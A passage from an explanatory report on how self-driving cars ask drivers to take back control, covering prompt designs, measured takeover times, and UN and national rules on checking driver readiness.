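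The prompt at the end of the notice was also unusual, because if a participant did nothing for ten seconds, the car drove past the exit and carried on along the motorway. This "take-over request" was therefore a takeover suggestion, judged by what the vehicle does when the driver does nothing. All the participants accepted it, but the experimenters had asked them to take the exit.

Forster and colleagues used three stages for a boundary that the driver could not ignore in the same way. The display turned from blue to orange for a seven-second announcement, then showed a calm "soft" request with a countdown for seven seconds, and finally an urgent "hard" request with three beeps for the last six seconds. When the system used a voice as well as tones, eight of the 17 drivers already had a hand on the wheel during the announcement. When it used tones alone, eight waited for the soft request.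 Only three in each condition waited for the hard request.

One driver in the voice condition put their hands on the wheel but never switched off the automation, even while passing through the confusing markings. A driver can evidently be ready without having taken control, so a staged prompt needs to make clear when the driver should do more than hold the wheel. The announcement in this experiment left this unclear because it came first but already asked the driver to take over "soon".

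People shown a countdown seem to take over before the last moment, even when they could wait. In a second experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, 37 participants saw a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation gave up control, with no hazard ahead. On average, they took over with 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds left, respectively. They rated the shortest countdown as more hurried than the longest, but its length had no significant effect on how they drove afterwards.

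All these designs are based on the assumption that the takeover will eventually be necessary, but often the car cannot yet determine whether it will be. For this case, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested requesting the driver's attention first, and control only if needed. In their simulator, 41 participants did a visual task while the car approached zebra crossings. Twelve seconds before a crossing, the car issued a monitoring request, which asked the driver to watch the road. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed seven seconds later. Otherwise, the car drove on and the driver could return to the task. In a second drive, the same participants received only a takeover request, five seconds before the car would have hit a pedestrian.

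Both versions therefore left five seconds between the takeover request and the collision, but drivers in the first version could also watch the road for the seven seconds before the request. They looked up when asked, responded faster to the takeover request and kept a larger safety margin to the pedestrians. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system, and preferred that version.

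Of the designs tested, this is the closest to a prompt that starts mildly and becomes mandatory only when necessary. It would suit heavy rain that may or may not end the operating domain, because the driver does not have to give up automated driving if the rain passes. However, the drivers with a monitoring request had 12 seconds of warning in total and the others had five, so part of the improvement may come from the extra time rather than from the two stages. A plain takeover request 12 seconds ahead would have separated the two explanations, but it would also have caused many needless takeovers.

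The other problem is that drivers can rely on the second prompt, the takeover request. In a final drive, Lu and colleagues left out this request even though pedestrians were crossing. Drivers had received the monitoring request and could see the road, but they responded later and with less time to spare than when the takeover request came. Some were apparently waiting for it. After the monitoring request, a Level 3 driver has to supervise the automation as a Level 2 driver would, and may not realise it.

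With a monitoring request, unlike a takeover suggestion, the driver also only has to watch the road, and the automation keeps control until a takeover request arrives. There is less reason to issue a monitoring request at the motorway exit, where nothing dangerous is coming.

### Stopping the film

Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to suspend any non-driving activity on its own displays, such as a film or a game, as soon as a takeover request begins. The interruption is hard to overlook, removes a reason to keep looking away from the road, and frees the screen for the request.

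The rule covers only equipment that the car controls, so a phone keeps playing and a driver can keep reading a book or magazine. Thirteen of Holländer and Pfleging's 24 participants preferred the phone to the built-in screen, and nine wanted the phone for messages and the larger screen for videos. Objects also take time to put down. The magazine readers in Forster's experiment looked up within a second and a half but needed another five to eight seconds, on average, to free their hands, and one of them switched the automation off while still holding the magazine.

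A car could send the prompt to a connected phone. About 40% of the participants in Holländer and Pfleging's interviews asked for it to appear on whatever device they were using. This would help drivers who are using a connected phone, but not those reading a book. To reach them, the car has to rely on sound and vibration, which is a good reason not to treat either as optional. The experiments described here did not measure how much pausing a film speeds up the driver's response.

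### The Level 3 systems that drivers could buy

According to Hua and colleagues, three companies had brought Level 3 systems to market by August 2025: Honda in Japan, BMW in Germany, and Mercedes-Benz in Germany, California and Nevada. Their prompts differ, even though the systems do much the same job in motorway traffic jams.

| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
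|---|---|---|---|
| Lights while the system drives | Blue | Turquoise | Turquoise |
| Takeover request | Lights turn orange and blink; the request escalates | Messages on two screens, red lights on the wheel, a chime and a tightening seat belt | Messages in the instrument cluster, with alerts for several senses |
| Time to respond | Undisclosed, an estimated 5 to 10 s | 10 s | Probably about 10 s |
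| If the driver does nothing | The car stops, moving to the outermost lane or the shoulder if there is one | The car stops in its lane with hazard lights on and contacts emergency services | The car stops in its lane with hazard lights on |

The Mercedes sequence comes closest to what worked best in the experiments, because it alerts the driver by sight, sound and touch at once. The seat belt is a good way to deliver the touch signal, since the driver has to wear it anyway and will feel it while holding a phone or a book. Honda's sequence ends better, because the car can leave the traffic lane, while the other two cars stop in their lane.

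A driver who changes from one make to another has to learn new colours. Honda uses blue for active automation and orange for "take over", whereas other makes use turquoise and red. Mercedes and BMW both use turquoise for active automation, in line with an SAE recommendation for the lamps that show other road users that the car is driving itself. Hua and colleagues point out that nobody has comprehensively evaluated these interfaces in use, so it is uncertain whether their alerts and colours bring drivers' attention back.

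Sales have been too low to settle the question, and some manufacturers have since paused Level 3. Hua and colleagues recommend that future systems show their status continuously, give the time or distance remaining until a request, and start with a visual alert, adding sound if the driver is slow to respond. Wang's results are a reason for caution about starting with only a visual alert when time is short. A visual alert can come first if it arrives minutes ahead as an early notice, but a request with ten seconds to go needs sound from the start.

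### Level 2 warnings

A Level 2 car also prompts its driver, but usually to remind them to keep supervising. The version of UNECE Regulation No. 171 that took effect in September 2024 requires the system to check that the driver is still involved by monitoring whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver is not involved, the system warns them.

A hands-on request asks the driver to hold the wheel, and an eyes-on request asks them to look at the road, but neither asks them to take over. A driver who puts their hands back on the wheel has complied with the hands-on request, even though the car is still steering.

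If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate. If there is still no response after the last warning, the system treats the driver as unavailable and starts the regulation's "risk mitigation function", which brings the car to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can propose or initiate lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane during this stop, if it can do so safely. While a warning is active, the system may not begin any manoeuvre, such as overtaking a truck.

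From outside, this stop looks like a Level 3 car's minimum risk manoeuvre, but the two systems behave differently at the end of the domain. A Level 3 system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, whereas a Level 2 system that detects it has crossed one of its boundaries goes into stand-by, notifies the driver immediately and withdraws its help in a controllable way. The regulation requires the manufacturer to allow for the driver's reaction time, but it can assume the driver is already looking at the road.

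The system must also inform the driver, with "appropriate lead time", when it identifies a boundary ahead. The regulation does not specify how long that is. The driver will get no notice of boundaries that the system cannot detect, but the manufacturer must document each one and justify why the car is still safe.

Some Level 2 systems do issue prompts that resemble suggestions. They propose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change to pass a slower car, and carry it out only if the driver confirms. The system may make such a proposal only for a justifiable reason, and it must show a specific visual signal and give the driver enough time to decide. If the driver does not confirm, nothing changes. Ignoring a takeover suggestion also changes nothing, but accepting one means taking over the driving rather than leaving the manoeuvre to the car.

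Regulation No. 171 acknowledges that drivers would benefit from a shared standard for messages and signals across manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Such a standard is needed even more in a car such as the BMW 7 Series, which offers both Level 2 and Level 3. A picture of two hands on a steering wheel could mean "hold the wheel" in one mode and "start driving" in the other, and the driver may have only a few seconds to work out which.

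## How quickly and how well do drivers take back control?

In experiments, drivers take about three seconds on average to first steer or brake after a takeover request, but some take more than 20 seconds. This first response comes partway through the takeover. For example, a driver can turn the wheel before knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading a magazine has to notice the request, look up, put the magazine down and bring hands and feet to the controls. The driver also has to understand the scene, decide what to do and do it. These steps overlap, so the driver may be watching the road while still putting the magazine down, and may grip the wheel without having checked a mirror.

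Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and listed how researchers had measured takeover time. All the measures start at the takeover request but end at different steps, and some papers used several measures.

| What the driver has done when the clock stops | Papers that timed it |
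|---|---|
| Looked away from the previous task | 3 |
| Fixed their eyes on the road | 6 |
| Begun to move a hand | 2 |
| Put a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal | 14 |
| Glanced at the side mirror | 3 |
| Switched off the automation | 30 |
| Made a first steering or braking input | 25 |
| Finished a lane change | 3 |

None of these measures shows when the driver understands the scene. The glance at the side mirror probably comes closest, since a driver needs it for a safe lane change, but only three papers timed it. Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, and researchers don't agree on what counts as one. The most common threshold is two degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel, but Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds ranging from a quarter of a degree to ten degrees.

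The time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready is a poor measure of whether they understand the situation. In their review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which this time hardly changed from one situation to the next, and they suggest that this part of the response is mostly reflex. A driver whose hands are on the wheel after two seconds may therefore have found the situation easy, or may not have assessed it yet.

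### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times, drawn from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

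Liang and colleagues describe these figures as 520 takeovers, but each is a group average or median, so individual times must have varied more widely. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and was probably using the available time rather than struggling to respond.

Most of the evidence comes from urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues classed 295 of the average takeover times as highly urgent, typically because a collision was no more than eight seconds away, and only 83 as not urgent. Drivers took a mean of 2.25 seconds to take back control in the urgent cases and 3.95 seconds in the non-urgent ones. A prompt for a motorway exit a minute ahead is a non-urgent case.

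Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied planned takeovers because they are more common than emergencies. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system, and took control when it asked them to, under no time pressure. Their median takeover time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in urgent experiments, depending on the task. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to look at the whole range of times, not just the average.

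*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. A recorded voice asked them to take control or hand it back every 30 to 45 seconds, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. The median time to take control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the motorway.

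Real traffic may not be why the Tesla drivers responded faster, because the two groups also had different controls. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, whereas the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also had extended driver training and had used driver assistance before, unlike the simulator drivers. Even so, the slowest response on the motorway took 15.41 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers nearly half a kilometre in that time, and a Level 3 car may begin its automatic stop after ten seconds.

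Takeover times recorded in manufacturers' own cars are much shorter. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers, and calculates a mean of 1.14 seconds. Many of these drivers were probably professional test drivers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a similar average of 0.84 seconds for Google's professional drivers. These times are a poor guide to how a driver who is reading will respond, because professional test drivers are paid to watch for failures.

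| Evidence | Typical time | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| 129 studies, nearly all in simulators (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s (mean) | 19.79 s (average of the slowest group) |
| Simulator, no urgency (Eriksson and colleagues) | 4.56 s (median) | 25.75 s |
| English motorways, no urgency (Eriksson and colleagues) | 3.08 s (median) | 15.41 s |
| Four manufacturers' cars (cited by Liang and colleagues) | 1.14 s (mean) | 3.10 s (average for the slowest manufacturer) |

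In an experiment by Li and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many slow drivers a time budget must accommodate. If response times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 12 would need more than seven seconds and about one in 80 more than ten. In a fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day to drivers like these, roughly 120 drivers a day would still not have responded after ten seconds.

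The true numbers could be quite different, because the shape of the curve is an assumption and some drivers may have taken their time, since the situation was not urgent. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data for a similar reason: crashes may come from extremely rare responses, such as that of a sleeping driver, and averages contain almost no information about those. They did find that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably also lengthens the tail of slow responses.

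### What makes drivers faster or slower

Drivers take control more slowly when they are given more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues found that, in experiments comparing a short time budget with a long one, the longer budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time. But the effect levels off at longer budgets. In a study by Wu and colleagues, listed in Liang's review, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.98 seconds with 7, 3.47 seconds with 11 and 3.08 seconds with 15.

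Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. Takeover times from urgent experiments are therefore close to the fastest drivers can manage, while times from relaxed experiments partly reflect how quickly drivers chose to respond. Neither type of experiment measures exactly how long drivers need to take over well.

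Holding something in the hands also delayed takeovers, by 1.33 seconds on average, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a fixed screen. This fits Forster's magazine readers, who looked up quickly but were slow to free their hands. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not be allowed to use handheld devices if urgent takeovers are possible. Level 3 drivers may find that hard to accept, because many will want to use their phones.

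Surrounding traffic added about half a second to takeover times across the studies. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, also listed in Liang's review, drivers without another task took about 2.5 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which these effects multiply. It starts from an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other road users to consider, for which the average is 2.15 seconds. If the situation is not urgent, that time rises by 59%. A handheld device adds 26%, and other road users add 20%. For someone reading on the way to a busy motorway exit, treating the magazine as a device, the average is

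2.15 s × 1.59 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 s

This is nearly twice the 2.72 seconds that researchers usually quote, and it is still only an average.

Drivers respond faster with practice, reacting a second sooner on their second takeover than on their first. They also responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request, for instance from the weather or traffic. The channel of the prompt also affects response time, mainly because drivers are slow to respond to a purely visual request.

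Age has less effect than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference across six experiments comparing younger and older drivers, though in some the groups' average ages were as far apart as 20 and 70. Körber and colleagues also found no significant difference, but in the experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Researchers have rarely tested drivers over 80, so these findings provide little evidence about them.

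The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that a long period of automated driving changed drivers' state but did not affect how well they took over, which depended much more on the traffic situation. But when Feldhütter and colleagues gave fatigued and alert drivers five seconds to take over, the fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing. Both results can be true if mild fatigue does little harm and severe fatigue does a lot, or if fatigue matters mainly when time is short.

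Drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to take back control than alert drivers with no other task, but this figure comes from five studies at most. Closing one's eyes in a laboratory is also not the same as sleeping, and a driver who is fast asleep may not respond at all.

### Seven seconds' warning in light and heavy traffic

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested whether one fixed time budget suits different situations. They put 57 drivers, aged 18 to 72, in a simulated car that drove itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway. When the car was seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from a crash that blocked its lane, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver then had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return.

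Each driver did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of mental load. The load came from a memory task in which a blue box moved around a display. In the easiest version, drivers responded to the box's current position, and in the harder ones they pressed a button when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Afterwards, drivers rated their satisfaction and their fear of an accident, and moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

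No drivers crashed, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer in time to hitting the obstacle. They were also less satisfied, felt more at risk and felt they had less time. The harder memory tasks also brought drivers closer to the obstacle and made them feel less safe, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, or how much time they wanted. Drivers doing a demanding mental task may therefore not realise that they need more time.

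The researchers then looked at the "takeover buffer", the part of the time budget that remains after the driver's first input. Results were best with a buffer of five to six seconds, and the researchers recommend about this length for their adaptive budget.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that recommendation than it seems. The budget was always seven seconds, so a buffer of five to six seconds means that the driver took over within one to two seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they had more time left, but they may also have been more skilled or had easier traffic. The experiment also cannot show that results stop improving beyond a six-second buffer, because few drivers could take over in under a second. Researchers would have to give similar drivers different budgets in the same traffic to settle both points.

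What the drivers asked for is more informative. If *T* is the median takeover time of a group of drivers, in seconds, the budget they preferred was close to

preferred budget = 0.86*T* + 6.14

Drivers who needed two seconds to take over wanted about 7.9 seconds in total, and those who needed five wanted about 10.4. By this formula, a time budget of ten seconds would satisfy drivers who take over within about 4.5 seconds, which is less than the 5.2-second average calculated above for drivers reading in traffic.

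The researchers turned these preferences into a rule. The system predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The resulting time budget matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with a 13% smaller average error. However, most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done about as well. The rule also gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Nobody in the experiment drove with the adaptive budget.

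Earlier studies made similar recommendations. In the ten studies in Liang and colleagues' review that suggested a time budget, the suggested budget exceeded the mean takeover time by an average of six seconds. But in eight of the ten, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried. The six-second margin may therefore depend as much on which budgets researchers chose to test as on how much time drivers need.

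### Is a quick response a safe one?

Takeover time is popular partly because it is easy to measure, but researchers need other measures to judge whether the driving afterwards was safe. For avoiding an obstacle, the most common is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if both kept their current speeds, and the minimum is its lowest value during the manoeuvre. For lane keeping, researchers usually measure how much the car's position in the lane varies. Of the 71 papers Cao and colleagues reviewed, 17 used the minimum time to collision, 19 used the variation in lane position, and only seven counted collisions.

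Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A driver who brakes very hard can keep a long time to collision but may then be hit from behind. Collisions matter most, but most experiments have too few of them to compare designs. In Liang's experiment, 57 drivers with nine takeovers each would make 513 takeovers without a crash. By a standard rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a crash rate as high as one in 170 takeovers, which would be intolerable on real roads.

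When drivers face the same obstacle with the same warning, those who respond sooner generally have better outcomes. In Liang's experiment, drivers who took over within one or two seconds braked more gently and kept a larger margin than those who took longer. This is partly because a driver who starts to steer with five seconds left has more room than one who starts with two.

Across situations, drivers respond fastest when a collision is close, so a short takeover time is often a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered violently. Cao and colleagues cite Roche and Brandenburg's finding that drivers pressed the brake harder when the time budget was shorter. A manufacturer that warned drivers later could therefore reduce its average takeover time while making its cars more dangerous.

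When Radlmayr modelled the data from two of his experiments, takeover time and braking depended strongly on the individual driver, whereas the time to collision hardly did. Some people seem to be habitually slower to take over without ending up much closer to the obstacle. A rule that judged drivers on reaction time alone would probably penalise some careful ones.

Drivers also need time after their first input to return to normal driving. Pipkorn's drivers needed 15 seconds or more to refocus on the road, over five times the average takeover time. It is harder to tell when their steering settles, because most measures of steering and lane keeping cover a whole stretch of manual driving. They show how much the car wandered but not when it stopped wandering. Liang's experiment provides partial evidence for a single lane change. Once drivers had begun to act, neither the traffic nor the memory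 task significantly changed how long they needed to get out of danger. Drivers who took longer also braked and steered more sharply.

### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. This would fit the faster times on the motorway, though the different controls could also explain them.

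Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators are still reliable for comparing conditions, because their simulator and motorway times correlated strongly. However, they calculated the correlation after matching drivers by age, gender and experience, then sorting each set of times from shortest to longest. Two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly, so the result suggests that the times were similarly distributed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that a design that helps drivers in a simulator will help them on the road.

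Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in everyday use. Participants are usually awake, sober and aware that a request is coming. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, so many of the averages include practised responses. The automated stretches can also be very short. A commuter might read for 40 minutes and get one request, but drivers in Liang's study had at most a minute to become absorbed in their task, and those in Eriksson's received a new instruction every 30 to 45 seconds.

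Leaving out drivers who never responded is a more serious omission. According to Zhang and colleagues, studies excluded these drivers from the average takeover time because they had no takeover time to report. A prompt that many drivers miss could therefore have a shorter average than one that every driver responds to, if the drivers who miss it would have been slow to respond.

Drivers also get faster with practice on real roads. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two on-road studies in which takeover times fell over several rides. How much practice drivers get will depend on how often the system prompts them to take over. A driver prompted twice on every commute will be experienced within a month, but one prompted twice a year will remain a beginner.

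### What real traffic jams add

Bazilinskyy and colleagues took their eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car drives itself. The participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel and watched live video of the road on a television screen. When the car slowed to 60 km/h or less in a jam, the participant could press two buttons on the wheel to switch on the "automation" and press them again to take over.

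The main part of the drive lasted 73 minutes on average. In that time, the experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests across the group, or one every six or seven minutes per person. This rate is not realistic, because the experimenters triggered some requests at random and did not all apply the same criteria. Participants also took over 43 times without being asked.

Most experiments do not allow for those voluntary takeovers. The simulated system drove cautiously and sometimes left a large gap to the car in front. The assessors worried that this would annoy the drivers behind, so they took over to close the gap or change lanes. Nothing in these situations required the system to request a takeover, so a study that starts timing at a request would not have recorded them.

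The assessors also wanted to know why the car had asked them to take over. In a simulator, a crashed car or lane closure ahead usually explains the request. In the traffic jam, participants sometimes saw nothing unusual and began to search for a cause. One wondered whether the system had reacted to a motorcyclist, and another guessed that it was the traffic lights. Searching for a hazard that does not exist leaves a driver with less attention for the surrounding traffic. Participants said they checked their mirrors straight away to see how much space they had before braking or changing lanes.

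One assessor reported that the red screen and beep of an urgent request sent their hands to the buttons "automatically", perhaps before they were fully prepared to drive. This would have counted as an excellent takeover in an experiment that measured only the time to switch off the automation, even if the assessor was not ready to drive. Another participant pressed the buttons too early, while the screen was still changing, and the system did not seem to react.

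The study has no data on steering or braking after a takeover, because the hidden driver remained in control throughout. Its findings come from what participants said aloud, which the researchers sorted into themes with a large language model. Other language models produced similar themes from the same transcripts, but this is a weak check because the models may make the same mistakes. No human analyst sorted the transcripts independently.

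One assessor attributed staying alert throughout to professional habit, and another admitted that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite an on-road study of people who were new to Level 2 systems. As these drivers spent more time using the automation, they did other things at the wheel more often and were less bothered by not watching the road closely. They were still supposed to be watching it, whereas Level 3 drivers are allowed to stop.

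## Can the vehicle tell whether the driver is ready?

A car can easily detect whether someone is in the driver's seat, and a camera can usually detect whether that person is awake. No sensor directly measures whether the driver knows what the traffic is doing. Regulations therefore rely on substitutes, such as where the driver is looking, and a driver may pass those checks within a second or two of looking up.

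### Presence, availability and readiness

A driver is present when in the seat with the belt fastened, available when awake and able to respond to a request, and ready when aware enough of the road to drive now. A Level 3 driver reading a magazine is present and available but not ready. The system's design permits this because the driver only has to be ready by the time they take control.

| Sensor | Presence | Availability | Readiness |
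|---|---|---|---|
| Seat and belt | Direct evidence | None | None |
| Steering wheel | Some: a touch suggests that someone is there | Some: a deliberate movement suggests a conscious driver | Very little |
| Camera | Direct evidence | Good evidence from eyelids, blinking and head movement | Indirect evidence from gaze |

None of these sensors is fully reliable. A seat sensor registers weight, so a heavy bag can register as a person, and a belt switch detects only that the buckle is closed. Steering sensors that measure how hard the driver twists the wheel can miss hands resting lightly on it. Others detect touch, which shows that the driver is holding the wheel but not why. Cameras usually use infrared light, so they work in the dark, but sunglasses or a raised newspaper can hide the driver's eyes.

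Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show whether the driver is ready, because people can look at a car without taking in its speed or noticing that it is about to change lanes. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, raised this problem for Level 2 systems in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), arguing that a driver who is watching the road may not be mentally ready to drive.

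### Regulation No. 157's availability test

United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires a Level 3 lane keeping system to check that the driver is present and available for as long as the system is driving. The driver may be out of the seat for at most one second. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that the driver is available. The regulation's examples of these signs are an input to a control that only the driver can use, blinking, eye closure, and a conscious movement of the head or body.

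The system must immediately give a distinctive warning if the driver fails this test or if the system can no longer monitor at least two signs. The warning continues until the driver reacts appropriately or the system begins a takeover request, which it must do if the warning has lasted 15 seconds.

Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after giving two valid signs, and the system uses the full time allowed at each step.

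| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The warning begins | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | The takeover request begins | 1.6 km |
| 55 s | The car may begin its automatic stop | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | The car comes to rest, braking at 4 m/s² | 2.1 km |

The driver could therefore be asleep for about a minute before the car stops. A good system should respond much faster, because it may classify the driver as unavailable at any time and a camera can detect closed eyes within seconds. Meanwhile, the automation keeps driving. The delay matters most if roadworks or heavy rain end the operating domain during that minute, because the system will then request a takeover from a sleeping driver, and the car will probably have to stop by itself.

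Two signs can come from the same sensor. The camera detects both blinking and eye closure, so a newspaper in front of the driver's face can hide both. The system then has to find other signs, such as body movement, or it will warn the driver even if they are wide awake. The manufacturer chooses the signs and must justify the choice with documented evidence.

### Awake but unaware of the traffic

The availability test is meant to check only whether a driver is likely to respond to a takeover request. A driver reading a magazine blinks several times a minute and moves to turn the pages, and that could be enough to pass for an entire trip without once looking at the road. A driver watching a film could also pass without knowing that a truck has been alongside for the last kilometre.

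Under Regulation No. 157, the vehicle checks the driver's attention when the driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or have turned their head mainly towards the driving task.

The regulation does not specify how long the driver must look. The manufacturer declares how the system confirms attention, and the technical service, which tests the vehicle for approval, assesses the method. A driver who puts down the magazine, grips the wheel and looks ahead for a second might pass, although Pipkorn's drivers needed 15 seconds to refocus. A driver who has looked only ahead also hasn't checked the lane beside the car, which matters if they need to change lanes around a closure.

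Drivers can also take control in ways that do not require this check. A driver holding the wheel can press the off switch, and the regulation does not require the switch to check where the driver is looking. In a car that met only the minimum requirements, a reflex like the one Bazilinskyy's assessor described could leave the driver in full control before they had looked at the road.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving systems

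The broader UN rules come in two versions, a global technical regulation and Regulation No. 185. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. The legal adoption of Regulation No. 185 is still pending, although AUTOCRYPT describes it as adopted on the same occasion. The United Nations notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have until the end of January 2027 to object.

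Adopting the global version does not immediately change what carmakers have to do. Each participating country, including the US, is then expected to start its own process for putting some or all of the text into national rules, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A country that finds it cannot do so has to explain why in writing.

In both versions, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not. If the user does not respond, an ADSF-1 vehicle must reach a safe state called a "mitigated risk condition". An ADSF-2 feature must reach one without anyone's help. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International points out that the vehicle may still have a human user on board, and that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operating domain.

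Before handing over control, the system must check that the user is "suitably engaged". The check covers contact with the steering wheel and where the user is looking. In April 2026, the drafting group accepted a change to the wording on gaze, from "a" to "the" driving task relevant area. The accompanying explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides this area into zones: the windscreen, the left and right windows, the inside mirror, both outside mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one zone or at several.

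This flexibility could make the check more useful than a test for eyes on the road. On an empty motorway, a look through the windscreen may be enough. If a lane is closing, the system could also require a glance at the mirror on the side where the driver will have to merge. But a manufacturer could choose an easy test, and a glance at one zone is weak evidence of what the driver has understood. The explanation comes from a draft guidance document, which the World Forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

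The new rules also give manufacturers more freedom in how they prove that their checks work. According to Japan's representative, as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) than on strict pass/fail tests. Under a draft explanation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, test users should reflect the people expected to use the system and should not all be engineers. An engineer who knows what the camera monitors will probably pass more easily than a commuter.

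UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform after sale. If that monitoring covers failed handovers, it could show whether drivers who passed the check then drove safely.

### Proposed changes to the handover

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed several changes in September and October 2026, none of which is in force. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs, the group wants to tighten the definition of "suitably engaged". Instead of having to touch the wheel, the user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls. The user would also need to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. The system could take account of the user looking at several areas rather than one.

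That last requirement, an appropriate response, could be the most important of the changes because it provides evidence of what the driver can do, not just where the driver is looking. If the road bends slightly and the driver steers smoothly through the bend, the driver has at least noticed it. Under another proposal, the system would gradually reduce its steering and braking as the driver took over, and could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. The handover itself would then be part of the test, although a few seconds of good steering still would not prove that the driver had noticed a motorcycle behind.

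If time ran out before the user was suitably engaged, the system would have to end the handover and bring the car to a safe state. If the user had started the handover, the system could return to automated driving instead. In either case, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why. Otherwise, a user holding the wheel might not know that the car was still driving itself.

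The group also wants the rules to specify that an advance notification telling the user to prepare does not start the handover procedure. A car could then notify the user several minutes before a motorway ends without starting the countdown to a compulsory stop.

The working group responsible for the next phase first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. The first cars approved under the new rules may therefore use the less detailed version of the check.

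### China's national standard

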